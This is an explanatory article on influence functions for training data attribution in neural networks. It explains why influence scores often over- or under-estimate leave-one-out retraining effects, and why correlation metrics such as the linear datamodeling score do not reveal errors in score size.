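# Truncated influence functions and the over-scoring of training examples in neural networks

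## What an influence score estimates

An influence function is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would differ if one example had been absent from its training data. It gives each training example a number, the influence score, which is the estimated effect on a chosen behaviour of the model, such as its error on a particular test image. Influence functions are among the most widely studied tools for training data attribution, the task of estimating how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does.

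The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how well statistical procedures work when data depart from their assumptions. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to its data, which approximates the effect of a slight change to the data, such as adding or deleting one observation. For decades statisticians applied the idea mostly to small problems, some with as few as 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

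*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, data curation, and credit and payment for rights holders among the current uses of attribution. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) adds filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts to documents.

All of these uses depend on the scores being roughly right, and in neural networks they often are not. A score can be far larger than the change that results from removing the example and retraining. Here, "over-scoring" means that excess, and a "truncated influence function" is an influence function computed with some part left out, either to save time or to limit the scores. Neither is an established term. Scores can also be too low. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the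 data.

### Leave-one-out

Suppose a language model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", and its training data includes a particular encyclopedia article. The direct way to find out what the model would do if it had been trained without that article is to delete the article, retrain from scratch, and give the new model the same prompt. The measured change is the retraining effect, usually called the leave-one-out effect when only one example is deleted.

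Finding the leave-one-out effect of every example takes as many training runs as there are examples. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of five million sentences against GPT-2-type language models, so this would have required five million training runs for each model, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Retraining can also be used to check a finished attribution, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, call this computationally prohibitive for large models.

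An influence function approximates the effect of deleting a training example. It uses calculus to find how the trained parameters would change if the example's weight in training were reduced by a tiny amount, then extrapolates linearly to full removal.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next text. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over the n training examples.

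The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of p slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples are generally not zero, but they cancel, because shifting the parameters to fit one example better would fit others worse. If an example with a nonzero gradient is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so the minimum moves slightly and retraining gives slightly different parameters.

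How far the parameters move depends on how steeply the loss rises around the minimum, which the Hessian, H, describes. H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its eigenvectors are p mutually perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvector. In a long, narrow valley, a step towards either wall raises the loss quickly, so the eigenvalue in that direction is large. A step along the valley floor hardly changes the loss, so the eigenvalue there is small, and the floor is a low-curvature direction. An eigenvalue of zero means the loss has no curvature in that direction, and a negative one means the loss curves downwards, so the model is not at a minimum.

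The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, has the same eigenvectors as H, but each eigenvalue h becomes 1/h. It converts a pull on the parameters into a displacement, which is larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

### From reweighting to a score

Write R(θ) for the average training loss, θ₀ for the trained parameters that minimise it, and z for the example in question. Now add a small extra weight ε on z:

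θ(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the trained model, and setting ε = −1/n removes z, because z's share of the average is 1/n.

At any minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this condition with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term becomes the Hessian times the rate at which the parameters move, and from the second only the gradient on z survives:

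H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0

and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The influence of z on the parameters is −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀), the rate at which they change as extra weight ε is added to the loss on z. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the parameters should change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Suppose a model is a single number θ fitted to the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(θ − z)² on each observation z. The best θ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient on the observation 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimate has the right direction but is a quarter too small, which means the formula under-scores the observation. In this model, the shortfall is always 1/n of the true change, where n is the number of observations, so with a thousand observations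 it would be 0.1%.

Parameter changes mean little to a user, who normally cares about some output. Call the input of interest the query, q, and let the output be the model's loss on it. By the chain rule, the change in that loss is the query's gradient times the change in the parameters:

score(z, q) = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

In words, this is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient, divided by the number of training examples. The raised T turns the column of slopes into a row so that the product is a single number. Yu and colleagues write the same product for language models, with a document in place of z.

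With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z was helping, and a negative score means that removing z would lower it. Papers use different conventions. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving z more weight instead of less, which flips every sign. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from adding a copy of an example, ε = +1/n. Because the approximation is linear, adding and removing an example give scores of the same size.

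Papers also differ on whether to include the factor 1/n. Many drop it, which doesn't change the ranking because the factor is the same for every example. But comparing the size of a score with a measured retraining effect requires the factor.

### What the inverse Hessian contributes

Along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the score splits into a sum with one term per direction:

score(z, q) = (1/n) Σₖ qₖ gₖ / hₖ

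Here qₖ and gₖ are the components of the query and training gradients along direction k, and hₖ is the curvature eigenvalue in that direction. An example gets a large score when its gradient overlaps with the query's, and the overlap counts for more where the curvature is low. The same overlap counts 10,000 times as much in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 as in one with eigenvalue 100.

In a well-behaved model, a high score for z is correct when its gradient points along a direction in which the rest of the data hardly varies, even though it can look like an artefact. Koh and Liang explain the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of z. Along such a direction, the parameters can move far without raising the loss on the other examples much, so only z was constraining them.

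"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tests the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, on a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the query's label scored as helpful and every image with the other label scored as harmful. With the full formula, many images with the query's own label scored as harmful. The shortened formula misses these because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either, and the labels alone determine the sign of the score.

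The score also depends on the length of the training gradient. An example the model already fits with confidence has a small gradient in this classifier, so it tends to get a small score. When Koh and Liang removed this factor, they overestimated the influence of many images whose true score was close to zero.

### What has to hold

The derivation needs four things.

1. The average training loss has one lowest point. If there are several, or a whole flat valley of them, "the parameters after retraining" does not pick out anything definite.
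2. Training has reached that point. Otherwise the gradient condition at the start of the derivation is false.
3. The loss has second derivatives, and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is above zero, so that the inverse exists and the point really is a minimum.
4. Removing the example is a small change. The formula takes the slope at ε = 0 and follows it all the way to −1/n, and it treats the query's loss as a straight line over the same stretch.

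Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies the first and third conditions, and an ordinary optimiser can get close enough to satisfying the second. Only the fourth remains a concern, and it usually becomes safer to assume as the dataset grows, though an extreme outlier can still break it. Neural networks commonly break the first three too because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, their minima are often not unique and people rarely train them to convergence.

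### The version that practice uses

A network's Hessian is too big to invert directly. A model with a hundred million parameters has a Hessian with ten quadrillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the parameter count. The Hessian may also have no usable inverse, because some of its eigenvalues can be zero or negative.

Practitioners therefore change the matrix before inverting it. The usual form, which Grosse and colleagues use and which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, also give in their review, is, with the sign and the 1/n fixed as above,

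score(z, q) = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ now stands for whatever parameters training ended with, converged or not. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to H that treats the network's outputs as if they depended on the parameters in a straight line. For the usual loss functions it has no negative eigenvalues, although it can have zeros. I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ, so none of them is zero any more and the inverse exists. This step is damping, and it limits how much any single low-curvature direction can add to a score.

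The data do not determine λ, so researchers have to choose it. Koh and Liang, who damped H instead of G, used 0.01 for a small image network whose Hessian had failed the third condition. Sindlinger and colleagues compared 0.01 with 0.1. They also note, from earlier theoretical work, that the standard methods for making the matrix invertible change what is being estimated, moving it away from the leave-one-out effect. A damped score can therefore differ from the retraining effect even when the formula is evaluated exactly.

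Although the matrix is large, the formula doesn't require computing its inverse, only the product of the inverse and one vector. This is called the inverse-Hessian-vector product, even when G + λI replaces H. Applying the inverse to the query gradient rather than to the training gradients means doing this computationally intensive step once instead of once per training example. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors. Grosse and colleagues count this ordering among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

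To compute a single inverse-Hessian-vector product, iterative methods repeatedly multiply the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of steps. Grosse and colleagues instead fitted a compact, layer-by-layer approximation to G, which they could invert with little compute and reuse for every query. They computed scores for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, but only over the parameters of one type of layer and a fraction of the training text.

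## What it means for a score to be too high

For one training example and one query, let s be the example's influence score, including the factor 1/n, and let r be its retraining effect in the same units. The score is too high in magnitude if |s| > |r| and too low if |s| < |r|. In the earlier example of fitting a mean, the observation 10 had a score of −1.5 and a retraining effect of −2, so its score was too low in magnitude. If s and r have opposite signs, a helpful example looks harmful or a harmful one looks helpful, and it hardly matters whether the score is also too high in magnitude.

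An example can also rank too high, as when it comes tenth in the training set sorted by score but five-thousandth in the set sorted by retraining effect. Whenever one example ranks too high, another must rank too low, but the scores themselves can all be too large at once.

Errors of addition arise when someone sums the scores of a group of examples to predict the effect of removing the whole group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) defines the group's actual effect as the change after retraining without the group. The scores are too high for the group if their sum is larger in magnitude than that effect, and too low if it is smaller.

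The scores of a group of documents can sum to more than the group's effect even when each score is correct. Suppose a model can answer a question only by combining two facts, and each fact appears in one document. Removing either document lowers the log-probability of the answer by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. The correct scores are 1 and 1, which sum to 2, twice the group's effect. If the two documents are instead copies of each other, removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the log-probability by 1, so the correct scores sum to 0.

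*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) calls scores that are too large "over-estimations". The nearest established use of "truncated" is narrower than the one here. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "truncated Neumann series" for an infinite sum for the inverse Hessian, cut off after finitely many terms.

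### Measuring size and rank

For a single training example, the natural measure of over-scoring is the ratio s/r. A ratio of 10 means tenfold over-scoring, and a ratio of 0.5 means the score is half what it should be. The ratio is useless when r is close to zero, which is common, so when measuring many examples together it is better to plot their s and r values and fit a line.

One way to check the size of the scores is to fit a line with the score on the horizontal axis and the retraining effect on the vertical axis. A slope of 1 means the scores are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.1 suggests they are ten times too large. Retraining is noisy, so its effect goes on the vertical axis, where noise makes the slope less certain but does not bias it. Noise on the horizontal axis flattens the line, so random error in the scores also lowers the slope. Looking at the plot can help show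 whether the scores are inflated or just scattered.

Most papers report a correlation instead. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, and equals 1 when they lie exactly on a rising line, however steep or shallow. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library for comparing attribution methods, uses Pearson correlation for leave-one-out tests. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the two orderings agree.

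*Cross-Loss Influence Functions* illustrates the difference between correlation and size. It compares standard scores with a variant for queries whose loss differs from the training loss. On synthetic data, the variant correlated with leave-one-out retraining about as well as the standard scores or better. The standard scores could be wrong by orders of magnitude, an error the variant was less prone to.

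Spearman correlation isn't very sensitive to rank errors at the top of the list either. If 1,000 examples are in perfect order except that the ten with the smallest effects are in the first ten places, the top ten are all wrong, but the Spearman correlation is still 0.94. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 for both a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers and a somewhat larger one trained on handwritten digits. The estimates tracked the measured changes apart from their scale in the flower network, but differed substantially from them in the digit network.

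### The linear datamodeling score

Leave-one-out tests remove one training example at a time. The most common alternative today is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TRAK* as a general test of attribution methods. For one query, it works as follows.

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, for example half the data.
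2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. The sum is the prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the m predictions and the m recorded outputs.

A method's LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries. The same retrained models are used for every query, and Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 are needed. If helpful examples have positive scores, the output must rise as the model improves, as the log-probability of the right answer does. Otherwise the correlation has the wrong sign.

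The third step assumes that effects add up. Influence functions already make this assumption because, as Park and colleagues point out, a first-order approximation in the example weights is the same thing as additivity. The assumption can still make predictions less accurate. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits models that predict the output directly from which groups of training data are present, without assuming that effects add. One such model reached a rank correlation of 0.738 when it predicted outcomes directly, but an LDS of 0.386 when its predictions came from summed scores.

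A low LDS can also come from the retraining. Two models trained on the same subset will differ, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define the target as the average output over this randomness. In practice, people average a few runs per subset: Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, used three. The noise that remains pulls the measured correlation towards zero:

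measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for Spearman. Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43 for an image classifier. At that value, even perfect scores would reach an LDS of only about 0.77 with five runs per subset and 0.48 with one. LDS values from papers with different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare without a correction.

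### Why a high LDS says nothing about size

Suppose three training examples have retraining effects of 1, 2 and 3, and a method gives them scores of 10, 20 and 30. Every score is ten times too large, so a line predicting the effects from the scores has slope 0.1. But the Spearman correlation is still 1 because the scores are in the right order, and the Pearson correlation is 1 because the points lie on a rising line.

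The LDS is also unaffected when every score is too high by the same factor. If the effects are additive, the subsets containing two of the three examples contribute 3, 4 and 5 to the output, and the predictions are 30, 40 and 50, so the LDS is 1. Dividing every score by ten corrects the sizes and leaves the LDS at 1. If the order had been poor, the division would not have improved it.

So a high LDS does not show that over-scoring has been fixed, and a uniform correction cannot raise the LDS. Adding 100 to every score also leaves the LDS unchanged. All the subsets have the same number of examples, so every prediction rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, even though examples that have no effect now have scores of 100. The correlation is computed separately for each query, so the scores could be too large by a factor of two for one query and a factor of a thousand for the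 next without changing the LDS.

A correction that changes some scores more than others can raise or lower the LDS. A rise means the summed scores order the subsets better, but their sizes may have become less accurate. Zheng and colleagues measured an LDS of 22.4% on an image generator when they used gradients of its training loss, as the theory prescribes. The LDS rose to 32.4% when they instead used gradients of the squared length of the network's output, a choice they describe as theoretically unjustified. There is no particular reason to expect scores computed this way to match the size of a change in the loss.

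Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, measured both kinds of error for TRAK in a simulation small enough for exact leave-one-out retraining. TRAK, the attribution method from the paper that introduced the LDS, is closely related to influence functions. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters, then projects the gradients onto a smaller number of random directions to compress them. The study compared queries identical to the training example, where the effect should be large, with unrelated queries, where it should be small.

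| | Identical query, 5th percentile | Unrelated query, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearising | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Also projected to half the dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Also projected to a tenth | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearising inflates these figures by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, but even the weak effects among identical queries stay larger than the strong ones among unrelated queries. Projecting to half the dimensions brings the scores down closer to their true values but makes the two groups harder to tell apart, so it looks like an improvement only if judged by size. With a tenth of the dimensions, the scores are far too low and the groups overlap.

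### Hard cases

Suppose we fit a parameter θ to only two observations, both equal to 1, with a weak penalty of 0.05θ² that pulls θ towards zero. The best θ, which minimises the penalty plus ½(θ − 1)² for each observation, is 0.952. Removing one observation lowers θ to 0.909, a drop of 0.043, while the influence formula predicts a drop of 0.023, about half the true value. Removing both lowers θ to 0, a drop of 0.952, while their influence scores sum to 0.045, about a twentieth of the true value.

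Suppose another method splits the joint effect equally and gives each copy 0.476. The scores add up to the effect of removing both copies, but each is eleven times the leave-one-out effect. No pair of scores can be right for both the removal of one copy and the removal of two, so whether a score is too high depends on which removal it is supposed to predict. This situation isn't rare in web text. *GRASP* (2026) calls the additive form brittle for data with duplicates and clusters of similar documents, and adds a term for interactions between examples.

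A photo of a cat with the label "dog" often gets a very high self-influence, the score it receives when it is also the query. That score can be accurate even though the photo is worthless as training data. The network predicts "dog" for the photo only because it memorised it, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains for mislabelled data in general. If the network were trained without the photo, the loss on that label would jump.

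For other queries, the same photo may have almost no effect, and a large score would then be over-scoring. *TAKE* (2026), which concerns compressing text datasets into much smaller ones, describes a "hard-sample bias" in self-influence scores. Clean examples have gradients near zero at the end of training, so noisy and difficult ones dominate the scores. This bias helps people find wrong labels but makes it harder to choose good examples to keep. It does not establish whether an example's score matches its retraining effect.

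Removing one example can change a model's output by less than the output varies between training runs. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) expresses doubt that removing one image out of 1.2 million can alter a model measurably. The effect is still defined as the difference between the average output with the example and the average without it, but measuring it can take many training runs. Suppose the true effect is 0.001 and the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Eight runs with the example and eight without give a standard error of 0.005 for the difference, which is five times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 800 runs of each kind.

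Sixteen runs are still plenty to show that a score of 0.05 is much too high, though not by what factor. They could not detect the error in a score of 0.0001, which is ten times too low. Leave-one-out tests on large models are therefore better at exposing over-scoring than under-scoring, so one should be a little cautious about using them to judge how often each error occurs.

Scores can also be compared with references other than retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence scores in neural networks often matched retraining poorly but closely matched the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they already were. A score can estimate that effect accurately and still be much too high as a forecast of retraining, which is the relevant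 reference for someone who wants to know what the model would have been without the data.

### When size matters

Editing a model requires a parameter change of the right size. Unlearning, for example, aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. An influence-based method does this by moving the parameters by the predicted amount, and a step in the right direction that is ten times too long can badly damage the model. Lyu and colleagues argue that an accurate parameter change matters more in editing than in attribution, and that people have used the standard formula more for attribution than for direct editing because it is unreliable.

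When scores are used for credit and payment, the effect of an inflated score depends on the contract. If a company divides a fixed sum among rights holders in proportion to their scores, a uniform tenfold error makes no difference, because scores of 10, 20 and 30 give the same shares as 1, 2 and 3. If the company pays a set amount per unit of effect, the same error makes it pay ten times too much. Under either contract, getting the ranking right is not enough, since scores of 1, 2 and 300 keep the same order but give 99% of the money to one party. Duplicates are also a problem here, because two publishers of the same article could each have a leave-one-out effect of nearly zero.

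Finding bad data depends mostly on how the scores rank the examples, because a person will check the list from the top and stop when time runs out. Deng and colleagues test how well scoring methods find bad data by flipping some training labels, sorting the examples by self-influence, and measuring how often an example with a flipped label ranks above one with a correct label. In their summary of results for neural networks, none of the nine methods did better than random at predicting leave-one-out effects, but seven did better than random at finding the flipped labels.

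## Why scores come out too high in neural networks

The influence formula divides the gradient by the curvature, so it predicts larger parameter changes in flatter directions. If a direction has an eigenvalue of a billionth, a gradient component of a millionth gives a predicted change of 1,000 before dividing by n. Neural networks have many nearly flat directions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier measurements in which most Hessian eigenvalues clustered near zero, and calls this a considerable source of errors and instability.

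Practitioners estimate the Hessian from samples of the data, so it contains errors. In low-curvature directions, dividing by a small eigenvalue magnifies these errors by the same factor as the gradient component. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) discusses how the effect of this noise depends on the size of the eigenvalues. The noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it makes the ranking less reliable. It also makes scores larger in magnitude on average, most visibly for examples whose true effect is close to zero.

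### When the large move is real

When a fully trained model has an exactly quadratic loss, removing an example really can move it far along a flat direction, so a flat direction does not by itself make a score wrong. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), which studies simpler statistical models that minimise a sum of losses, gives a formula for the leave-one-out change in which pulls along flatter directions move the parameters most. In a quadratic model the influence estimate is, if anything, too small, because removing an example also removes the curvature it contributed. This is why the estimate fell short in the earlier example of fitting a mean.

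Low-curvature directions carry useful information in neural networks too. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, computed scores for two small image classifiers, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). They kept only the directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. But the LDS does not measure the size of scores, so the terms from the low-curvature directions could still have been much too large.

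Flatness causes over-scoring only if something stops the parameters before they move as far as the formula predicts. Training can end too soon, or the loss can become steeper along the way.

### Training that ends too soon

Consider a single direction with curvature h, and two runs of gradient descent from the same starting point, one with the example z and one without. Both use the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. Let δ be the difference between the two runs along this direction, and g the gradient of z along it, which for simplicity stays constant. At every step the absence of z pushes the runs apart by ηg/n, while the curvature draws them back together:

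δₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) δₜ + ηg/n

The difference starts at zero, so after T steps it is

δ = (g/n) · (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ) / h ≈ (g/n) · (1 − e^(−ηTh)) / h

where the raised T in the middle expression is the number of steps. In a steep direction the exponential vanishes and δ is g/(nh), exactly as the influence formula predicts. In a nearly flat direction δ is about ηTg/n, because T pushes of ηg/n can't add up to more than that. The influence formula has no such limit.

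*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression for training on random batches, treating the average gradient and Hessian as constant over a stretch of training. Its example uses a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, so ηT is 10. The table shows what each calculation multiplies g/n by at those settings.

| Curvature h | Influence formula, 1/h | After 100 training steps |
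|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 0 | undefined | 10.0 |
| −0.1 | −10 | 17.2 |

At a curvature of 0.0001, the formula predicts a move a thousand times too large, only because training stopped before the parameters converged in that direction. Stopping early always makes the formula's term too large for a direction with positive curvature. It also changes the ranking of examples, since the excess is greatest for those whose gradients lie mostly in flat directions. Bae and colleagues point out that 1/(h + λ), with λ = 1/(ηT), behaves much like the multiplier in the last column, which gives a reason for damping beyond making the matrix invertible.

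Longer training reduces the excess. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the effect obtained by differentiating through the whole training run converges to the influence function. But convergence can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.0001, the parameters take 100,000 steps to cover 63% of the predicted distance.

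### Loss that steepens

The influence formula measures the curvature of the loss at the trained parameters and assumes it is the same everywhere. If the loss is nearly flat along some direction but curves upwards more sharply further out, the parameters move less than the formula predicts. Suppose the loss at distance x along that direction is 0.0005x² + 0.25x⁴, and removing an example changes its slope by −0.001 at every x. The curvature at x = 0 is 0.001, so the formula predicts a move of 1, but the new minimum is at about 0.097. If the loss levels off further out instead, the formula predicts too small a move.

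The formula's quadratic approximation of the loss is reliable only near the trained parameters, so steepening of the loss matters most where the formula predicts a long move. How flat the loss is in a direction at the trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to how far retraining would move them in that direction.

### Zero and negative eigenvalues

The Hessian has no inverse when an eigenvalue is zero, but the effect of finite training is still well defined, as the fourth row of the table shows. Zero eigenvalues are common. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) could not invert the Hessian of its small test network because several eigenvalues were zero or nearly zero, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that loss landscapes are often singular or negatively curved.

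Negative eigenvalues reverse the signs of their terms in the score. In the last row of the table, the formula gives −10 and training gives 17.2. The formula calculates where the point of zero gradient moves, but gradient descent moves away from that point along a negatively curved direction, and the two runs separate faster and faster. Because the term has the wrong sign and can also be too small in magnitude, negative curvature mainly makes scores erratic rather than too high.

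Damping the exact Hessian can severely inflate scores when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is −0.0099 and the damping constant is 0.01, their sum is 0.0001, and the formula multiplies that gradient component by 10,000. Preventing this requires a damping constant larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. Schioppa and colleagues found an eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet, a common type of image network, for which their regularisation constant was around 0.0001. A constant above 5 would make all the small eigenvalues nearly equal after damping. The Gauss-Newton Hessian avoids this problem because it has no negative eigenvalues.

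### Gradients that have not reached zero

Many networks never reach a point where the gradients of all the examples cancel, although the derivation assumes they do. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the length of the gradient over the full training set. It fell during training on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. For GPT-2 it hardly fell, and on the larger image dataset ImageNet it rose, although the optimiser was still making steady progress.

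If someone removes an example from such a model's training data and continues training, the parameters drift towards a better fit of the remaining examples. The measured change then combines the effects of the removal and the extra training, while the influence score estimates only the effect of the removal. This drift does not inflate the score, but it can make a sensible score look wrong.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* tested this by continuing training twice, with and without the example, and subtracting one result from the other. For a small network trained on MNIST, the Pearson correlation with influence scores rose from 0.21 to 0.73. The paper also argues that influence functions are more useful than retraining for finding out what one example did, because the drift obscures its effect. That seems right if the alternative is to keep training the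 old model, but it is less persuasive if both models can be trained from scratch for the same number of steps, because the drift then largely cancels.

### Five gaps between the score and retraining

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* concluded that influence estimates in deep networks are often wrong. In reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer* split the difference between full retraining and the influence score into five parts. For each network, the researchers removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. They went from full retraining to the influence score in five steps, changing one thing at each step and measuring how much the network's outputs changed.

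1. Warm start: begin from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones.
2. Proximity: add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² for moving away from the trained parameters θₛ. This is equivalent to damping.
3. Non-convergence: replace the training loss with one that θₛ already minimises, so that the drift disappears.
4. Linearisation: treat the outputs as a linear function of the parameters and the loss as quadratic.
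5. Solver: replace the exact solution of that simplified problem with the output of an iterative method.

The results for five of the networks are below. Each number is the average distance between a network's outputs on the training data before and after the step. AlexNet, VGG13 and ResNet-20 are image networks, and the transformer is a two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank text collection.

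| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

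The warm-start gap was the largest in three of these networks, and the non-convergence gap was the largest in the other two. In logistic regression, all five gaps were zero to three decimal places. According to the study's summary, the first three gaps dominate. This is true of their total in every network, though the proximity gap was negligible for AlexNet.

Each gap is measured as a distance, which has no direction, so a large gap need not mean that scores are too high. The warm-start gap arises because a network has many minima and a run from scratch can settle in a different one. This makes the comparison less reliable but doesn't systematically raise or lower scores. The penalty behind the proximity gap restricts how far the parameters move, so it makes scores smaller. The solver also adds some damping when it stops early. A steepening loss would show up in the linearisation error,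 which was tiny everywhere except in the transformer.

So the decomposition is better at explaining why scores fail to predict retraining than why they are too large. The researchers had also damped every score, usually with a constant of 0.001, before measuring anything. Damping limits the long moves along flat directions that would otherwise cause most of the over-scoring.

They then varied the settings of a small MNIST network. Training it for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and making it wider reduced the linearisation error. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, reduced the discrepancy overall.

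*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) gives theoretical support for the last result. It analyses very wide two-layer networks and finds that the accuracy of the standard inverse-Hessian method depends on regularisation and is low when regularisation is weak. A penalty on large parameters adds curvature in every direction, so it raises the small eigenvalues in the real training loss as well as in the formula.

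### The question that influence functions answer

The first three steps of the decomposition change the question, and only the last two introduce errors in answering it. After the third step, the question is which parameters θ minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far that output has moved from the trained network's output yₛ. If ℓ(y, t) is the loss when the output is y and the label is t, then

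D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y, t) − ℓ(yₛ, t) − ∇ℓ(yₛ, t)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

D is the change in loss minus its linear approximation at yₛ. For the usual losses, minimising D amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions instead of the real labels. The second term of the PBRF raises the loss on z, as deleting z would, and the third is the proximity penalty. At the trained parameters, the first and third terms are both zero, their lowest possible value, so only the second term can move the parameters.

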